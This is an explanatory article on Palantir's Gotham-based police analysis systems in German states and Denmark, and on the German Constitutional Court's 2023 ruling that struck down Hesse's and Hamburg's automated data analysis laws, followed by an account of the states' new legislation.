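# Palantir's Police Software in Europe and the German Constitutional Court's 2023 Ruling

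## What the software does and which police forces bought it

Palantir Technologies is an American software company founded in 2003 that had early ties to the CIA. Its program Gotham links previously separate databases so that police can search or evaluate them together, which is known in Germany as automated data analysis. Police in three German states run systems on Gotham: Hessendata in Hesse, DAR in North Rhine-Westphalia and VeRA in Bavaria. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract in March 2025, and the Danish police have used a version called POL-INTEL since 2017. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the laws of Hesse and Hamburg on automated data analysis were unconstitutional. The court ruled on the statutes rather than on Gotham, which Hamburg's police did not have.

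### From separate files to a chart

Before Hessendata, police analysts in Hesse had to search each database separately to find out whether the police had a record of a phone number. David Frank, a detective, described this process to a committee of inquiry, whose findings are in the Hessischer Landtag's *Zwischenbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/3* (2019). After the attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, the Federal Criminal Police Office circulated about twenty phone numbers and a few Facebook accounts of the attacker, Anis Amri. Analysts used to type or paste every item on such a list into every database.

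With Gotham, the police first connect the source systems and load their contents into one platform. The records come in different formats, such as table rows, free text and call lists, and the software fits them to what Palantir calls an ontology, a model of which kinds of things exist and how they can relate to each other. *Missing link*, a heise online article on the architecture, describes the model's parts. Objects are things like persons, vehicles or incidents, and properties are their attributes, such as a name, a number plate or a date. Links join two objects and carry a label, for instance that a person uses a phone, was the passenger in a car, or is a witness or a suspect in a case. An officer can then search all the records at once and display the links as a chart.

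Officers have to link some of the data by hand. The message about Amri that Frank showed the committee contained only his surname. An officer marked the name, the software suggested the matching person from the database, and the officer confirmed the match. After that, a search for Amri's date of birth would find the message, even though the date does not appear in it.

In an invented example, detectives investigating a series of warehouse burglaries find a mobile number on a scrap of paper and enter it into Gotham. The software shows one phone with three links. The police information system lists the number under Adler, a man with a conviction for theft. A phone seized last year in a drugs case has the number in its contacts under a nickname. A woman named Brandt gave the number as her own when she reported a stolen bicycle two years ago. The detectives then ask for everything directly linked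 to Adler, and Gotham adds a van he was driving when a patrol stopped it, and his passenger, Conrad, whose file is linked to a burglary in another town. Within minutes, the chart shows four people, two phones, a van and several cases. Nothing on it proves that Conrad broke into a warehouse, and Brandt is there because she reported a theft. She may be Adler's partner, or she may have given up the number before he got it.

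The number of Brandts a real search can find depends on the databases behind it. Hessendata draws on three police databases: POLAS, the information system on criminal proceedings; CRIME, which holds data the police keep for future investigations; and ComVor, which officers use to process all their cases. Frank also listed call records from phone surveillance and from providers, the contents of seized phones, police telexes, and findings from social networks, which officers have to import separately because the police network has no direct connection to the internet. ComVor matters most for people whom nobody suspects, because it holds data on anyone who turns up in a case, including callers, victims and neighbours who saw something.

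For VeRA, the most detailed official list comes from Baden-Württemberg, which ordered its platform through Bavaria's contract and took over the name as well. The interior ministry set it out in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2025), describing the bill then before the state's politicians:

- The platform would permanently join the force's own case-processing records, its investigation files, its information systems (criminal files, wanted persons, stolen property, prisoners, fingerprints, photographs and DNA) and messages between police forces.
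- Officers could add other data for a single analysis: phone traffic and location data, the contents of seized devices, answers from other forces, entries from the registers of residents, vehicles and weapons, and saved material from the internet.
- Intelligence service databases would stay out, as would anything the police had obtained by bugging homes or secretly searching computers.

The ministry acknowledged that case-processing records typically concern many uninvolved people, and that wanted notices serve partly to gather information about witnesses and injured parties. The bill would bar uninvolved people's records from the analysis. In practice, this depends on how accurately each person's role in a case is labelled.

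None of this requires artificial intelligence. Baden-Württemberg ordered Gotham with a cut-down version of Foundry, Palantir's data integration product, and the ministry said that AI is in principle not possible with that combination. Palantir sells AI functions as a separate product, AIP, which heise online thinks customers could easily add. Even without AIP, the choice of sources and link types affects what an officer sees. Trapp (2026) asks in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts* what changes when software increasingly influences where the state directs its attention.

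### Hesse buys first

Hesse's police felt they needed such a tool in 2016, after the attacks in Paris, Brussels, Würzburg and Ansbach. In late May that year, the interior minister, Peter Beuth, led a delegation to the United States that included deputies from four parties, the state police chief and the head of the state's domestic intelligence office. They visited Google, Hewlett-Packard and others, and Palantir's staff showed them Gotham in Palo Alto. Beuth asked the police chief, Udo Münch, to find out whether Hesse could use something like it. Officers travelled to the Netherlands to see the program in use, and in the autumn T-Systems/Rola and Oracle presented their own products.

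On 31 May 2017, the state gave Palantir a contract for up to twelve months without an open tender, citing special urgency. On 14 December 2017, after a market survey, it awarded a long-term contract, initially for five years.

The Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal FDP, both in opposition, wanted to know who had chosen Palantir, when, and whether the police had broken procurement law. The Hessian state parliament set up a committee of inquiry in June 2018. It heard 17 witnesses, and an outside expert on whether other firms could have supplied something comparable. The majority found no breach of procurement law and no improper influence. This finding should be treated with some caution, because the governing Christian Democrats and Greens held seven of the thirteen seats, and the members from the SPD, the FDP and the Left party filed dissenting reports. The testimony is more informative.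 The state criminal police office had asked about software for linking data early in 2016, before the trip, so the minister had not invented the need. But the tip about Palantir came from the police chief's office, and the head of the unit that had to examine the firm testified that his people had never heard of it.

The police justified the purchase by citing the threat of Islamist terrorism, though the state's police act later allowed the analysis for a wider range of serious offences. Officers can open Hessendata from any workstation, and according to heise online they run several thousand queries a year. The inquiry committee had to consider whether publishing the price would harm the state's security. In September 2025, Baden-Württemberg's ministry still described Hesse's and Bavaria's contracts as secret.

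### A contract that other states could join

North Rhine-Westphalia followed in the early 2020s with DAR, a system for searching and analyzing the state's police databases together. heise online's *Palantir* confirms that the system runs on Gotham and calls it increasingly costly.

Bavaria, by contrast, held a Europe-wide tender in 2021 and 2022 that named no product. According to the government of Baden-Württemberg, in a petitions report of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, only Palantir could offer a market-ready program that met the requirements. The framework contract of 4 March 2022 lets the federal government and every state police force order on the same terms without holding their own tender. Bavaria's interior ministry explained in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 09.12. bis 11.12.2025* (2025) that each state decides for itself whether to order,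 while only the federal interior ministry can order a version for the whole country. Bavaria gets no discount when others join. The ministry gave no price for VeRA, saying only that its costs follow from the framework contract. By November 2024 the Bavarian police had enough experience running the platform to advise colleagues from Baden-Württemberg.

Baden-Württemberg's government decided on a platform in September 2024 as part of a security package, and the parliament budgeted money for it that December. The police technology office signed on 20 March 2025, shortly before a significant price increase under Bavaria's price list, which applied to orders after 21 March.

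At that point the state had no law that allowed its police to use the software. The bill went to the parliamentary groups on 30 July and had its first reading on 8 October. In its defence, the ministry said that work on the bill had begun before the signature, that the contract allowed but did not require the use of Gotham, and that nobody would run an analysis until the law was in place. Even if all of that is true, signing first left the police less time to use the software, because the contract ends after five years regardless of when they start. The ministry was aiming for live operation in the second quarter of 2026, more than a year into the term.

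The contract is worth about €25 million over the five years, and the ministry expected to spend about €2 million more on hardware, data lines and outside help. Palantir installs, adapts and maintains the system and provides some training. The rest of the contract is confidential, even from state legislators. Police may use the software to prevent danger but not to prosecute crimes, although prosecutors may use what a lawful preventive search turns up.

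### POL-INTEL in Denmark

Denmark also bought the software before passing legislation for it. In October 2016 the newspaper *Information* reported that the police and the security service, PET, had bought a platform from Palantir. *New legal framework for predictive policing in Denmark*, published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, adds that Palantir was one of three companies in a public tender for two systems, POL-INTEL for the police and PET-INTEL for PET. Little is public about PET's part of the purchase. When deputies asked in May 2025 whether Palantir was supplying PET's new analysis platform, the minister's reply, Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 10 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025), neither confirmed nor denied this.

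The legal basis is section 2 a of the Danish Police Act, a short provision added by Folketinget's *Lov om ændring af lov om politiets virksomhed og toldloven* of 8 June 2017. When their tasks make it necessary, the police may carry out "cross-cutting information analyses" on data they already process, and may collect data from public sources. The section leaves everything else to the justice minister.

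The minister's rules for POL-INTEL followed in September 2017, in Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om politiets behandling af oplysninger i forbindelse med tværgående informationsanalyser*. Officers may work with names when investigating crimes, preventing a specific offence or danger, responding to emergencies or controlling borders. For general prevention, supervision and other police business, they must use pseudonymised data and may identify a person only when strictly necessary. If analysing pseudonymised data reveals something relevant to a crime or a specific danger, officers may run a new analysis with names. They may not run analyses for purely administrative decisions or general information-seeking.

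The police may use all their own registers in POL-INTEL, as well as any other source the law lets them consult. They must delete data from investigations and specific prevention after ten years, and other data after three. The National Police can extend those periods by up to eight and five years respectively, and the period restarts when an officer reuses the data in a new analysis. People have no right to learn what POL-INTEL holds about them.

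The rollout ran from mid-2017 to early 2018. Folketinget's *Gevinstrealiseringsrapport POLINTEL* (2019), the official review of the project's benefits, counts eight connected sources by the summer of 2018, with air passenger data and reports of suspected money laundering following in 2019. Older registers took longer to connect than the police had planned. Historical phone data was not connected because of general problems with police use of such data, and the informant database got a separate design for security reasons. The contract ran to mid-2025. Palantir's licence cost 6.7 million kroner a year, roughly €900,000. Baden-Württemberg is paying about €5 million a year, but that also covers installation, maintenance and training, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

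Danish police use POL-INTEL for everyday work much more than the German debate would suggest. According to the National Police in Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 908 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2021), about 11,000 people used Finder, a quick search by person, address or vehicle. About 800 analysts and investigators had access to the full program, which includes maps, timelines and network charts. They must pass a course to use it. The benefits review counted about 796,000 searches a month, compared with 140,000 in two older programs in 2015, though counts from different systems are only roughly comparable. Staff in control rooms look people up in Finder while they handle emergency calls.

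The National Police is largely responsible for overseeing its own use of POL-INTEL. It is the data controller, keeps the list of sources, sets the detailed rules for unmasking, decides on extensions and checks the logs, which record all user activity. Palantir's consultants have access to the data in POL-INTEL when they develop and maintain the system. The police say the consultants hold security clearances and can access the system only on police premises, through the closed police network.

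Before the law passed, Denmark's national human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, criticised the draft in *Høringssvar til udkast til forslag til lov om ændring af politiets virksomhed*. It argued that searching several databases at once can be sensible, but it was "very concerned" about the power to analyse them together. The same distinction later mattered in the German dispute. The institute also wanted the law to specify when an analysis counts as necessary, and for which police tasks, but the act as passed has no such definition. *The Digital Leviathan*, a study from the IT University of Copenhagen, records that the National Police announced POL-INTEL as a "super-weapon" and a "quantum leap" into the future of law enforcement. *Scientification through privatization* (2025), an article in *Theoretical Criminology*, examines how a private company came to shape the Danish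 police's idea of scientific policing.

### Europol, the Netherlands and Britain

There is less evidence about other European forces. Europol certainly used Gotham in 2016, when Hessian officers visited its counter-terrorism centre in The Hague and found the software at the core of its work on large Islamist cases. It appears to have stopped since. According to heise online, Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the German parliament, has said that Europol gave up the software because it did not meet expectations. The same Hessian officers saw Dutch police using Gotham in Amsterdam. More recently, the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that the Marechaussee, the military police, had worked with Palantir under a contract that the justice minister had not disclosed to parliament. The minister answered deputies' questions about this in June 2026 in *Vragen van het lid Dassen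 (Volt)* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). In Britain, Bedfordshire Police has piloted a Palantir platform under the name Nectar.

### Who makes police law in Germany, and how a citizen can attack it

Germany has no single police act. Its constitution, the Basic Law, lets the sixteen states legislate in every field it does not give to the federation, and this includes most of the law on averting danger. Hesse can therefore allow an analysis that a neighbouring state forbids. The federation legislates for its own forces, chiefly the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, and for criminal procedure, so the same detective may act under state law when trying to stop an attack and under federal law when investigating one. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, Tobias Keber, said at a public hearing in November 2025 that the state's bill covered preventive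 police work and gave no basis for using the software to prosecute.

All of these laws have to respect informational self-determination, each person's right to decide in principle how others disclose and use their personal data. The Basic Law does not mention this right, but the Federal Constitutional Court derived it in 1983, in a case about the national census, from the protection of human dignity and of the free development of the personality. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may stop doing things they are entitled to do, such as going to a demonstration. The state may interfere with the right for an overriding public interest, but only under a clear and proportionate statute. A related rule, purpose limitation, lets an authority use data for a new purpose only under set conditions.

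At the same hearing, on a 13,474-signature petition against Gotham, the petitioner objected that merging the databases ignores the purpose for which the police collected each record. The state's police chief replied that the software gathers no new data and merely enables the police to know what they already know. The reply describes Gotham accurately but is incomplete as a legal defence, because under the court's case law linking and reusing data can interfere with the right just as collecting it can.

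Anyone who believes that a public authority has violated their basic rights can bring a constitutional complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court without paying a court fee. Complainants must normally go through the ordinary courts first and show that the act affects them personally, at present and directly. They can also challenge a statute itself within one year of its entry into force. This is a common way to challenge powers that police use secretly or without notice, since people who never learn of a search cannot challenge it. In such cases, complainants need only show that the power is reasonably likely to affect them. If the complaint succeeds, the court can void the provision or leave it in force temporarily, under conditions, while the parliament writes a new one. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights association in Berlin, has organised several complaints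 against automated data analysis on behalf of people such as journalists, lawyers and activists, whose work makes it likely that their names are in the files.

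## What the Federal Constitutional Court decided in February 2023

The GFF and several partner groups took Hesse's law to the Federal Constitutional Court in July 2019 and Hamburg's in November 2020. According to GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*, the complainants in Hesse included the lawyer Seda Basay-Yildiz and Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher whom the domestic intelligence service has watched since her youth. The Hamburg complainants included the defence lawyer Britta Eder and the journalists Sebastian Friedrich and Katharina Schipkowski, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*. Both complaints also challenged other surveillance powers, such as state spyware, but by the hearing on 20 December 2022, only the provisions on automated data analysis remained in the case. The court ruled on 16 February 2023 (1 BvR 1547/19 and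 1 BvR 2634/20), and its judgment is available in English as *Automated data analysis* (2023).

### What the two provisions allowed

Section 25a of Hesse's police act took effect in July 2018, when the police were already using Hessendata. Hamburg's parliament copied it with small changes into section 49 of its act on police data processing, in force from December 2019. The wording of both is in the full German text, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023). The police could run stored personal data through an automated application "in justified individual cases" for either of two purposes:

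- **Prevention:** to prevent crimes listed in section 100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the list of offences for which investigators may tap phones.
- **Danger:** to avert a danger to the security of the state, to a person's life, limb or liberty, or to valuable property that the public has an interest in preserving. Hesse added equally serious damage to the environment.

The analysis could establish connections between people, groups, organisations and things, filter out unimportant information, match new information to known cases and produce statistics. Neither provision listed the databases the police could use. Hamburg's provision covered only data in "police filing systems" and used the term "data interpretation" rather than "data analysis".

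Hesse's interior ministry told the court that 2,099 people had access to Hessendata and that they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these fell under the prevention power and 2,000 under the danger power. Hamburg's police had never used their provision.

The court reviewed only the prevention power, and only whether its threshold was high enough, meaning the facts the police must have before they may act. It declared the rest of the complaints inadmissible because the complainants had not shown in enough detail how the provisions could violate their rights. For example, they objected that the police did not have to notify anyone, but they did not explain why the states' other police and data protection rules did not already require this.

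### Reusing old data and producing new knowledge

The two governments argued that the software changed little. Hamburg compared an automated search to an officer looking something up in a file, and Hesse said Hessendata only brought together data that its police already held lawfully. The complainants answered that the police could profile people's personalities and social circles, and that the analysis would include many people who had done nothing to prompt it. Hesse's own data protection commissioner also considered the law unconstitutional. He had found that the police used Hessendata for projects covering whole fields of crime, without tying its use to the facts of a specific investigation.

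The Federal Constitutional Court partly agreed with the governments. It accepted that police have always reused what they know and combined it with other information. It also found that preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim, that the analysis helps to achieve it, and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. The police can therefore have such a power in principle. But using it interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose personal data go into the analysis, including people who are not suspected of anything. The court gave two reasons why the analysis interferes with this right, and each has its own legal test.

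One concern is that the police are using data beyond the occasion for which they collected them, so purpose limitation applies. The same authority may reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests, such as life or property, and may treat them as a simple lead without meeting the original threshold again. For a new purpose, the court applies a test called hypothetical recollection. The police may reuse the data only if the constitution would allow them to collect the data again, for the new purpose, by comparably intrusive means. For example, if detectives tapped a phone to solve a murder and overheard something about a shoplifter, they may not use the recording to catch the shoplifter, because they could not tap a phone for that purpose. The data must also provide a specific starting point for further investigation. Data from bugged homes and secretly searched computers have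 stricter protection. Every new use of them requires a danger of the kind that would justify collecting them in the first place.

The other reason is that the analysis can produce knowledge that was in none of the files. The court pointed out that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the linking, which limited what they could find out. The police buy analysis software to overcome that limit, which is legitimate, but the software can also assemble a picture of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have put together by hand. The court therefore treated the analysis as a separate interference that needs its own justification, even if the police respected the purpose of every record.

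### How the threshold rises

How strong that justification must be depends on how serious the interference is, which varies greatly with the design of the law. The table is based on the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023).

| What the law lets the analysis do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Reveal no more about people's lives than the police could realistically find by hand, or identify dangerous places without producing personal information | Purpose limitation may be enough |
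| Interfere less seriously, because the law restricts the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the aim is to protect a particularly weighty interest |
| Interfere seriously | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb or liberty, or the existence or security of the federation or a state |

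An identifiable danger is a lower threshold than the danger that police law traditionally requires, because the police need not yet foresee how the harm will come about. General experience is not enough, however, and specific facts must show what kind of incident may happen and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. The facts must also point to particular people about whom the police know enough to aim the measure mostly at them. The court requires the same threshold for most secret surveillance that reaches deep into private life.

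The severity of the interference depends mainly on the type and amount of data and on the method of analysis. A parliament can limit the data by excluding, for example, biometric data or data from social networks or intelligence services. It can also restrict the analysis to suspects and their close contacts, set deletion periods, make officers add files by hand for each analysis, or give only a few people access. The court also recognised that the interference with a person's rights is less serious if the software compares their data in seconds and finds no match, and the police do nothing further.

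The mildest method is a simple comparison, in which an officer enters a name and the system returns matching records. An open search, in which the software looks for statistical peculiarities without starting from a known fact, is much more serious, as is a machine's assessment of how dangerous a person is. Severity also rises with the rate of error, the risk of discrimination, and the difficulty of retracing how the software arrived at a connection, which can prevent mistakes from being found and corrected. Self-learning systems can make all of these problems worse. In the same passage, the court warned that third parties might secretly manipulate or access the data if the software is private or foreign, but it set no separate rule for this risk.

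Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it remarkable how thoroughly the court showed legislators ways to control the severity of the intrusion. A parliament that wants a threshold below identifiable danger must write the main restrictions into the statute. It must specify which datasets the police may use in the platform, rule out self-learning systems and limit how much of the analysis is automated. It can leave technical details to the authorities, but they must publish their rules. The court required publication because secret analyses rarely reach the ordinary courts, which could otherwise correct a vague rule.

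### A witness in an old file

Suppose a woman named Dorn saw a stabbing outside a bar in 2017 and gave the police a statement, her address and her mobile number. Nobody has ever suspected her of anything, but her details are still in the police's case-processing system.

If someone now threatens the owner of the bar, an officer may search for the address and find Dorn's statement. An officer could also have found it by hand in a filing cabinet, so complying with purpose limitation may be enough. The police took the statement to solve a crime and now want to use it to prevent one, which is a change of purpose. The test of hypothetical re-collection should still be easy to meet, because the police could ask Dorn the same questions again and an interview is a mild measure.

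A more powerful law might let officers link several named databases, but only from a known search term and without automatic further steps. They enter a suspected arms dealer's phone number and find Dorn's number in the contacts of a phone seized from him. She is now connected to a suspect, perhaps because he once repaired her car. If the restrictions are tight enough to put this law in the middle row of the table, the police could run the search to protect people's lives before there is an identifiable danger, but they would need such a danger to protect something less important.

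Under a law without limits on data or method, the software could search every file and the records of every phone mast the police have queried. It might rate Dorn as a likely accomplice because her phone was near three burglaries, when she works at a bakery around the corner. The police may use such a power only if specific facts already point to a danger, for example to someone's life. A series of burglaries would not normally be enough.

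### Why both provisions failed

The laws of Hesse and Hamburg belonged in the bottom row. Neither distinguished between suspects and people like Dorn. Hamburg's law limited the analysis to data in police filing systems, but this achieved little because those systems can contain data from other authorities, other states or foreign countries, and the police can create new ones at short notice.

Hesse's government argued that the general rules on purpose limitation already restricted the data, but statements at the hearing cast doubt on this. Participants agreed that the police were not labelling data by origin in practice, which makes it hard to tell what officers may reuse. The interior ministry said that any record in the case-processing system might help to prevent a crime, and that nobody recorded there was "uninvolved" in the police sense. On that reasoning, a rule that admits only relevant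 data would exclude almost nothing.

The federal data protection commissioner told the Federal Constitutional Court that a single query of phone mast records returns about 100,000 pieces of data. His Hessian colleague said that the results of such queries from the last two years were accessible. The ministry answered that the police used these records only under the power to avert danger. The court accepted that this limited the data in practice, but found that the law did not state the restriction clearly enough.

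The wording also set no limits on methods, so it covered open searches for statistical patterns, self-learning systems and predictions about how dangerous a person is. Hamburg's legislators had tried to exclude intelligent algorithms by replacing "analysis" with "interpretation", but the court saw no significant difference between the two words, and the list of things the police could do with the data had stayed the same.

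Powers this broad required the threshold of an identifiable danger, but the laws required only a "justified individual case". Hesse's interior minister had once explained that such a case could be a whole project linked to an investigation. At the hearing, his ministry described a narrower practice, none of which was written into the statute. The police first needed facts suggesting that someone had committed a listed crime, and then had to expect similar crimes to follow. The court thought this could be a starting point for a more restricted law. But the police also assumed that further offences were always imminent in entire fields of crime, and they treated all the data on the platform as suitable without checking closely.

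The list of crimes was another problem, since it included offences that consist only of preparing to do harm. Officers could therefore start an analysis because somebody might begin to prepare something. The prevention power also covered gathering information to prosecute crimes that nobody had yet committed.

### Why the court did not test the software

Hesse's officials repeatedly assured the court that Hessendata used no artificial intelligence. The court did not examine whether this was true, because it judges a police power by how far the law allows it to interfere with people's rights, even if the police have no intention of going that far or the technology does not exist yet. Under section 25a, the police could have added a self-learning system without asking parliament. They would only have had to consult the data protection commissioner, who had no power to stop them.

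bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court*, from a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, concludes that the court formulated its standards on the premise that the police would use AI. This is somewhat overstated. The standards cover everything from a simple name search upwards, and AI is one of several things that can make an analysis more intrusive. A law that bans AI can still fail because it lets in too much data.

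### What happened to the two laws

The court declared Hamburg's prevention power void. Nothing suggested that the police there intended to use it soon, so the city did not need it kept in force. The court declared Hesse's power only "incompatible" with the constitution and kept it in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. In doing so, it took into account that the Hessian police used the power regularly but had not exploited its most far-reaching possibilities.

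Until then, the police in Hesse could use the prevention power only under these conditions:

- Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime. For this the court chose section 100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the narrower list of offences for which investigators may secretly search computers.
- The circumstances had to suggest that similar crimes would follow and endanger people's life or limb, or the existence or security of the federation or a state.
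- Officers had to explain in writing, for each case, why these conditions were met and why the data they used could help to prevent the expected crime.
- They had to leave out data from bugged homes, computer searches, phone taps, phone traffic records, long observations, undercover officers, informants and similarly serious measures.

The court took the basic idea for these conditions from Hesse's existing practice and made it stricter. It added that the conditions did not determine the content of the new law, so they are a poor guide to what the constitution requires in the long run. The danger power stayed in force in both states.

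### The report that the court banned Palantir

The operative part of the judgment, which the federal government printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2023), concerns two provisions of state law and does not mention a product. The result would have been the same if Hesse had bought a program from a German company and kept the same statute. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) presented the ruling as a win for Palantir's critics. IAPP's *German Constitutional Court blocks police use of surveillance software* (2023), a news summary by an association of privacy professionals, went further and reported that the use of Palantir's software in Hesse and Hamburg was unconstitutional. This cannot be right for Hamburg, which had no such software. Police in Hesse could keep using Gotham the next day, under the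 danger power as before and under the prevention power with the new conditions.

The court's president, Stephan Harbarth, said that the states could now create a constitutional legal basis, according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023). Even the GFF, which won the case, reads the judgment as allowing police data mining in principle if a law sets clear conditions. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, places the ruling in a line of almost three dozen decisions on security authorities' information powers in which the court demanded corrections without rejecting the power altogether. Several parliaments have since written new laws. The ruling did not approve Gotham either, because the court never examined how the program works or whether Palantir is a suitable supplier.

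### What the court left open

Because much of the complaints was inadmissible, the court did not rule on several matters that the judgment discusses at length. It did not decide whether Hesse and Hamburg complied with purpose limitation, even though it had heard that nobody was labelling the data. It also did not decide whether the listed crimes were serious enough, or whether the rules on notification, legal remedies and oversight were adequate. It said that self-learning systems need special safeguards in police work but did not specify them. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, still considers many of the constitutional limits in this area unsettled.

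The thresholds also apply to the analysis, but the police have to assemble the data first. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that permanently pooling the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders is a serious interference even before anyone searches them. If so, a high threshold for searching would not be enough to justify the pool.

A parliament that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger has to limit the data and methods by law. The court expressly left open whether a parliament that adopts the strict threshold must do so too. If it doesn't have to, the police could include Dorn's statement in even the most powerful analysis, as long as they had specific facts pointing to a danger to someone's life.

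## Whether police need the analysis and whether the new laws permit it

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted in 2023 that automated data analysis helps the police to prevent serious crime. On this point, German constitutional law requires only that a measure be capable of advancing its aim, so nobody had to prove how much the software helps. Most of the public evidence on that question comes from the police forces that use it.

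### The police's case

Interior ministries argue, as Hesse did before the court, that the police already hold the data lawfully. They say the software only saves the police time, which is short after an attack. Supporters add that officers make the decisions. Bavaria's police act forbids automated decisions that have adverse legal consequences for a person or seriously affect them.

In 2023 Dirk Peglow, chairman of the detectives' union BDK, called on the state interior ministers to quickly create rules under which the police could run analysis systems constitutionally. He wrote that detectives were fighting criminal and terrorist networks as they had 20 years earlier, while crime was moving online by the day. In the Bundestag, the Christian Democrats wanted the federal interior ministry to reverse its decision on a federal version of VeRA. The title of their motion, listed in the Bundestag's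 *Wortprotokoll der 74. Sitzung* (2024), presents this as a way to keep law enforcement able to act. The federal government now wants such powers for its own police. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) justifies them by citing the threat from terrorist organisations, above all Islamic State.

### What the usage figures can show

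Before the ruling, Hesse's police used Hessendata in about 14,000 cases a year, according to the state's interior ministry. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, written for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) cite a June 2025 report by the broadcasters NDR and WDR that puts the figure at 15,000 uses a year, or about 60 per working day. "Cases" and "uses" may not be the same unit, but the ruling does not seem to have made the software rare in police work.

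The CCC concludes that officers use Hessendata for everyday policing, not just for the dangers and serious cases that the law names. This is plausible but unproven, because one large investigation can produce many searches. The number of searches does little to support the ministries' case either. It shows that officers find the program convenient enough to keep using it, but not how many searches turned up something new or pointed to the wrong person.

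Named investigations are more vivid evidence but have a similar weakness. The Hessian detective's account of the Amri case is good evidence that linking the databases shortens a search, but it does not establish that the time saved prevented a crime. Police forces also choose which successes to report, and have little reason to publicise searches that led nowhere. The same NDR and WDR report quotes the Hessian police's chief digital officer, who warned of a "large capability gap" without Palantir's help. The warning may well be true, but it comes from an organisation that has built its work around the program for years.

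No independent evaluation of Hessendata was publicly known in March 2026, according to Kurz and colleagues, and the law does not require one. In Bavaria, the Fraunhofer research institute SIT inspected the software once, in 2023, at a cost of €430,000. The software has probably changed a good deal since, and the inspection did not estimate how often it reports false hits. Denmark published an official review of POL-INTEL's benefits in 2019, but the state was judging its own project. A proper test would compare similar investigations with and without the software and count false leads as well as useful ones.

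### Who gets drawn in, and who finds out

Critics mostly accept that the software can find information, but they object to whose information it finds. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* points out that a person who witnessed an accident can end up in an analysis. That person will normally never learn of it.

The GFF's complaint against Bavaria explains how this can affect lawyers and journalists. If the police seize a suspect's phone and load its contents into VeRA, the contact list might include a reporter, with no note of why the suspect saved the number. Bavarian law protects professional confidences, but the GFF's lawyer, Moini (2025), argues in *Verfassungsbeschwerde* that the protection covers a fixed list of surveillance measures that does not include automated data analysis. The protection also depends on somebody recognising the contact as confidential,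 which software can hardly do from a name and a number.

Errors and prejudice in the files are harder to see. Kurz and colleagues note that the police stop members of minorities particularly often, which puts more of them into the databases. If patrols have stopped one man six times but have never stopped his brother-in-law, who has the same habits and friends, a search on the first man brings up several cars, passengers and places, while a search on the second brings up nothing. The resulting chart is misleading even though every record is accurate. Officers may also trust it too much because of automation bias, the tendency to question a computer's suggestion less than a colleague's.

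Hesse's law requires the police to ensure that they neither develop nor use discriminatory algorithms. The CCC welcomes this but doubts that the police can comply, since much of the distortion is in the data. The log the law requires records who opened the application but not what the software did with the data. After a few updates, it may be impossible to reconstruct why a link appeared. The CCC therefore wants the police to record which version and configuration they were using at any given time and whose data went into each analysis.

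### How the states rewrote their laws

The ruling set off what Bäuerle calls a wave of federal and state legislation. Hesse had to replace its section 25a and did so in 2023. Bavaria's Article 61a took effect on 1 August 2024. According to the GFF, the Bavarian police had by then used VeRA for at least a year without a legal basis. The table is based on Kurz and colleagues for Hesse and Moini for Bavaria.

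| | Hesse, section 25a | Bavaria, Article 61a |
|---|---|---|
| Data the police may combine | Case-processing and investigation files, police information systems, phone traffic and other telecommunications data, contents of seized devices, messages between forces | Under the first power, all the police's own automated systems and other lawfully collected data; under the second and third, only certain systems |
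| Excluded data | Data from bugged homes and secret computer searches | Under the first power, data from bugged homes unless the danger is urgent; under the other two, all data from bugged homes and computer searches, audio and video, and some biometric data |
| Data from the internet | No direct connection, but officers may import saved material | No direct automated comparison, but officers may add material by hand |
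| Occasion | Dangers, and prevention in serious cases | First power: at least an "impending danger" to listed weighty interests. Second: further particularly serious crimes are likely. Third: a danger or impending danger to a wider range of interests, including property |
| Self-learning systems | Allowed since December 2024 | Forbidden |

North Rhine-Westphalia's earlier law let the police analyse large amounts of data from many sources to prevent crimes. The state amended it extensively in late 2025, and the new version still lets the police use Gotham. Baden-Württemberg's bill, as the interior ministry described it in 2025, permanently links the main police databases, but only for prevention and without the records of uninvolved people.

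### Which data may enter

Parliaments can influence the severity of the interference most directly by choosing which data the police may analyze. Bergemann and Kinz find it hard to understand why parliaments have made so little use of this option.

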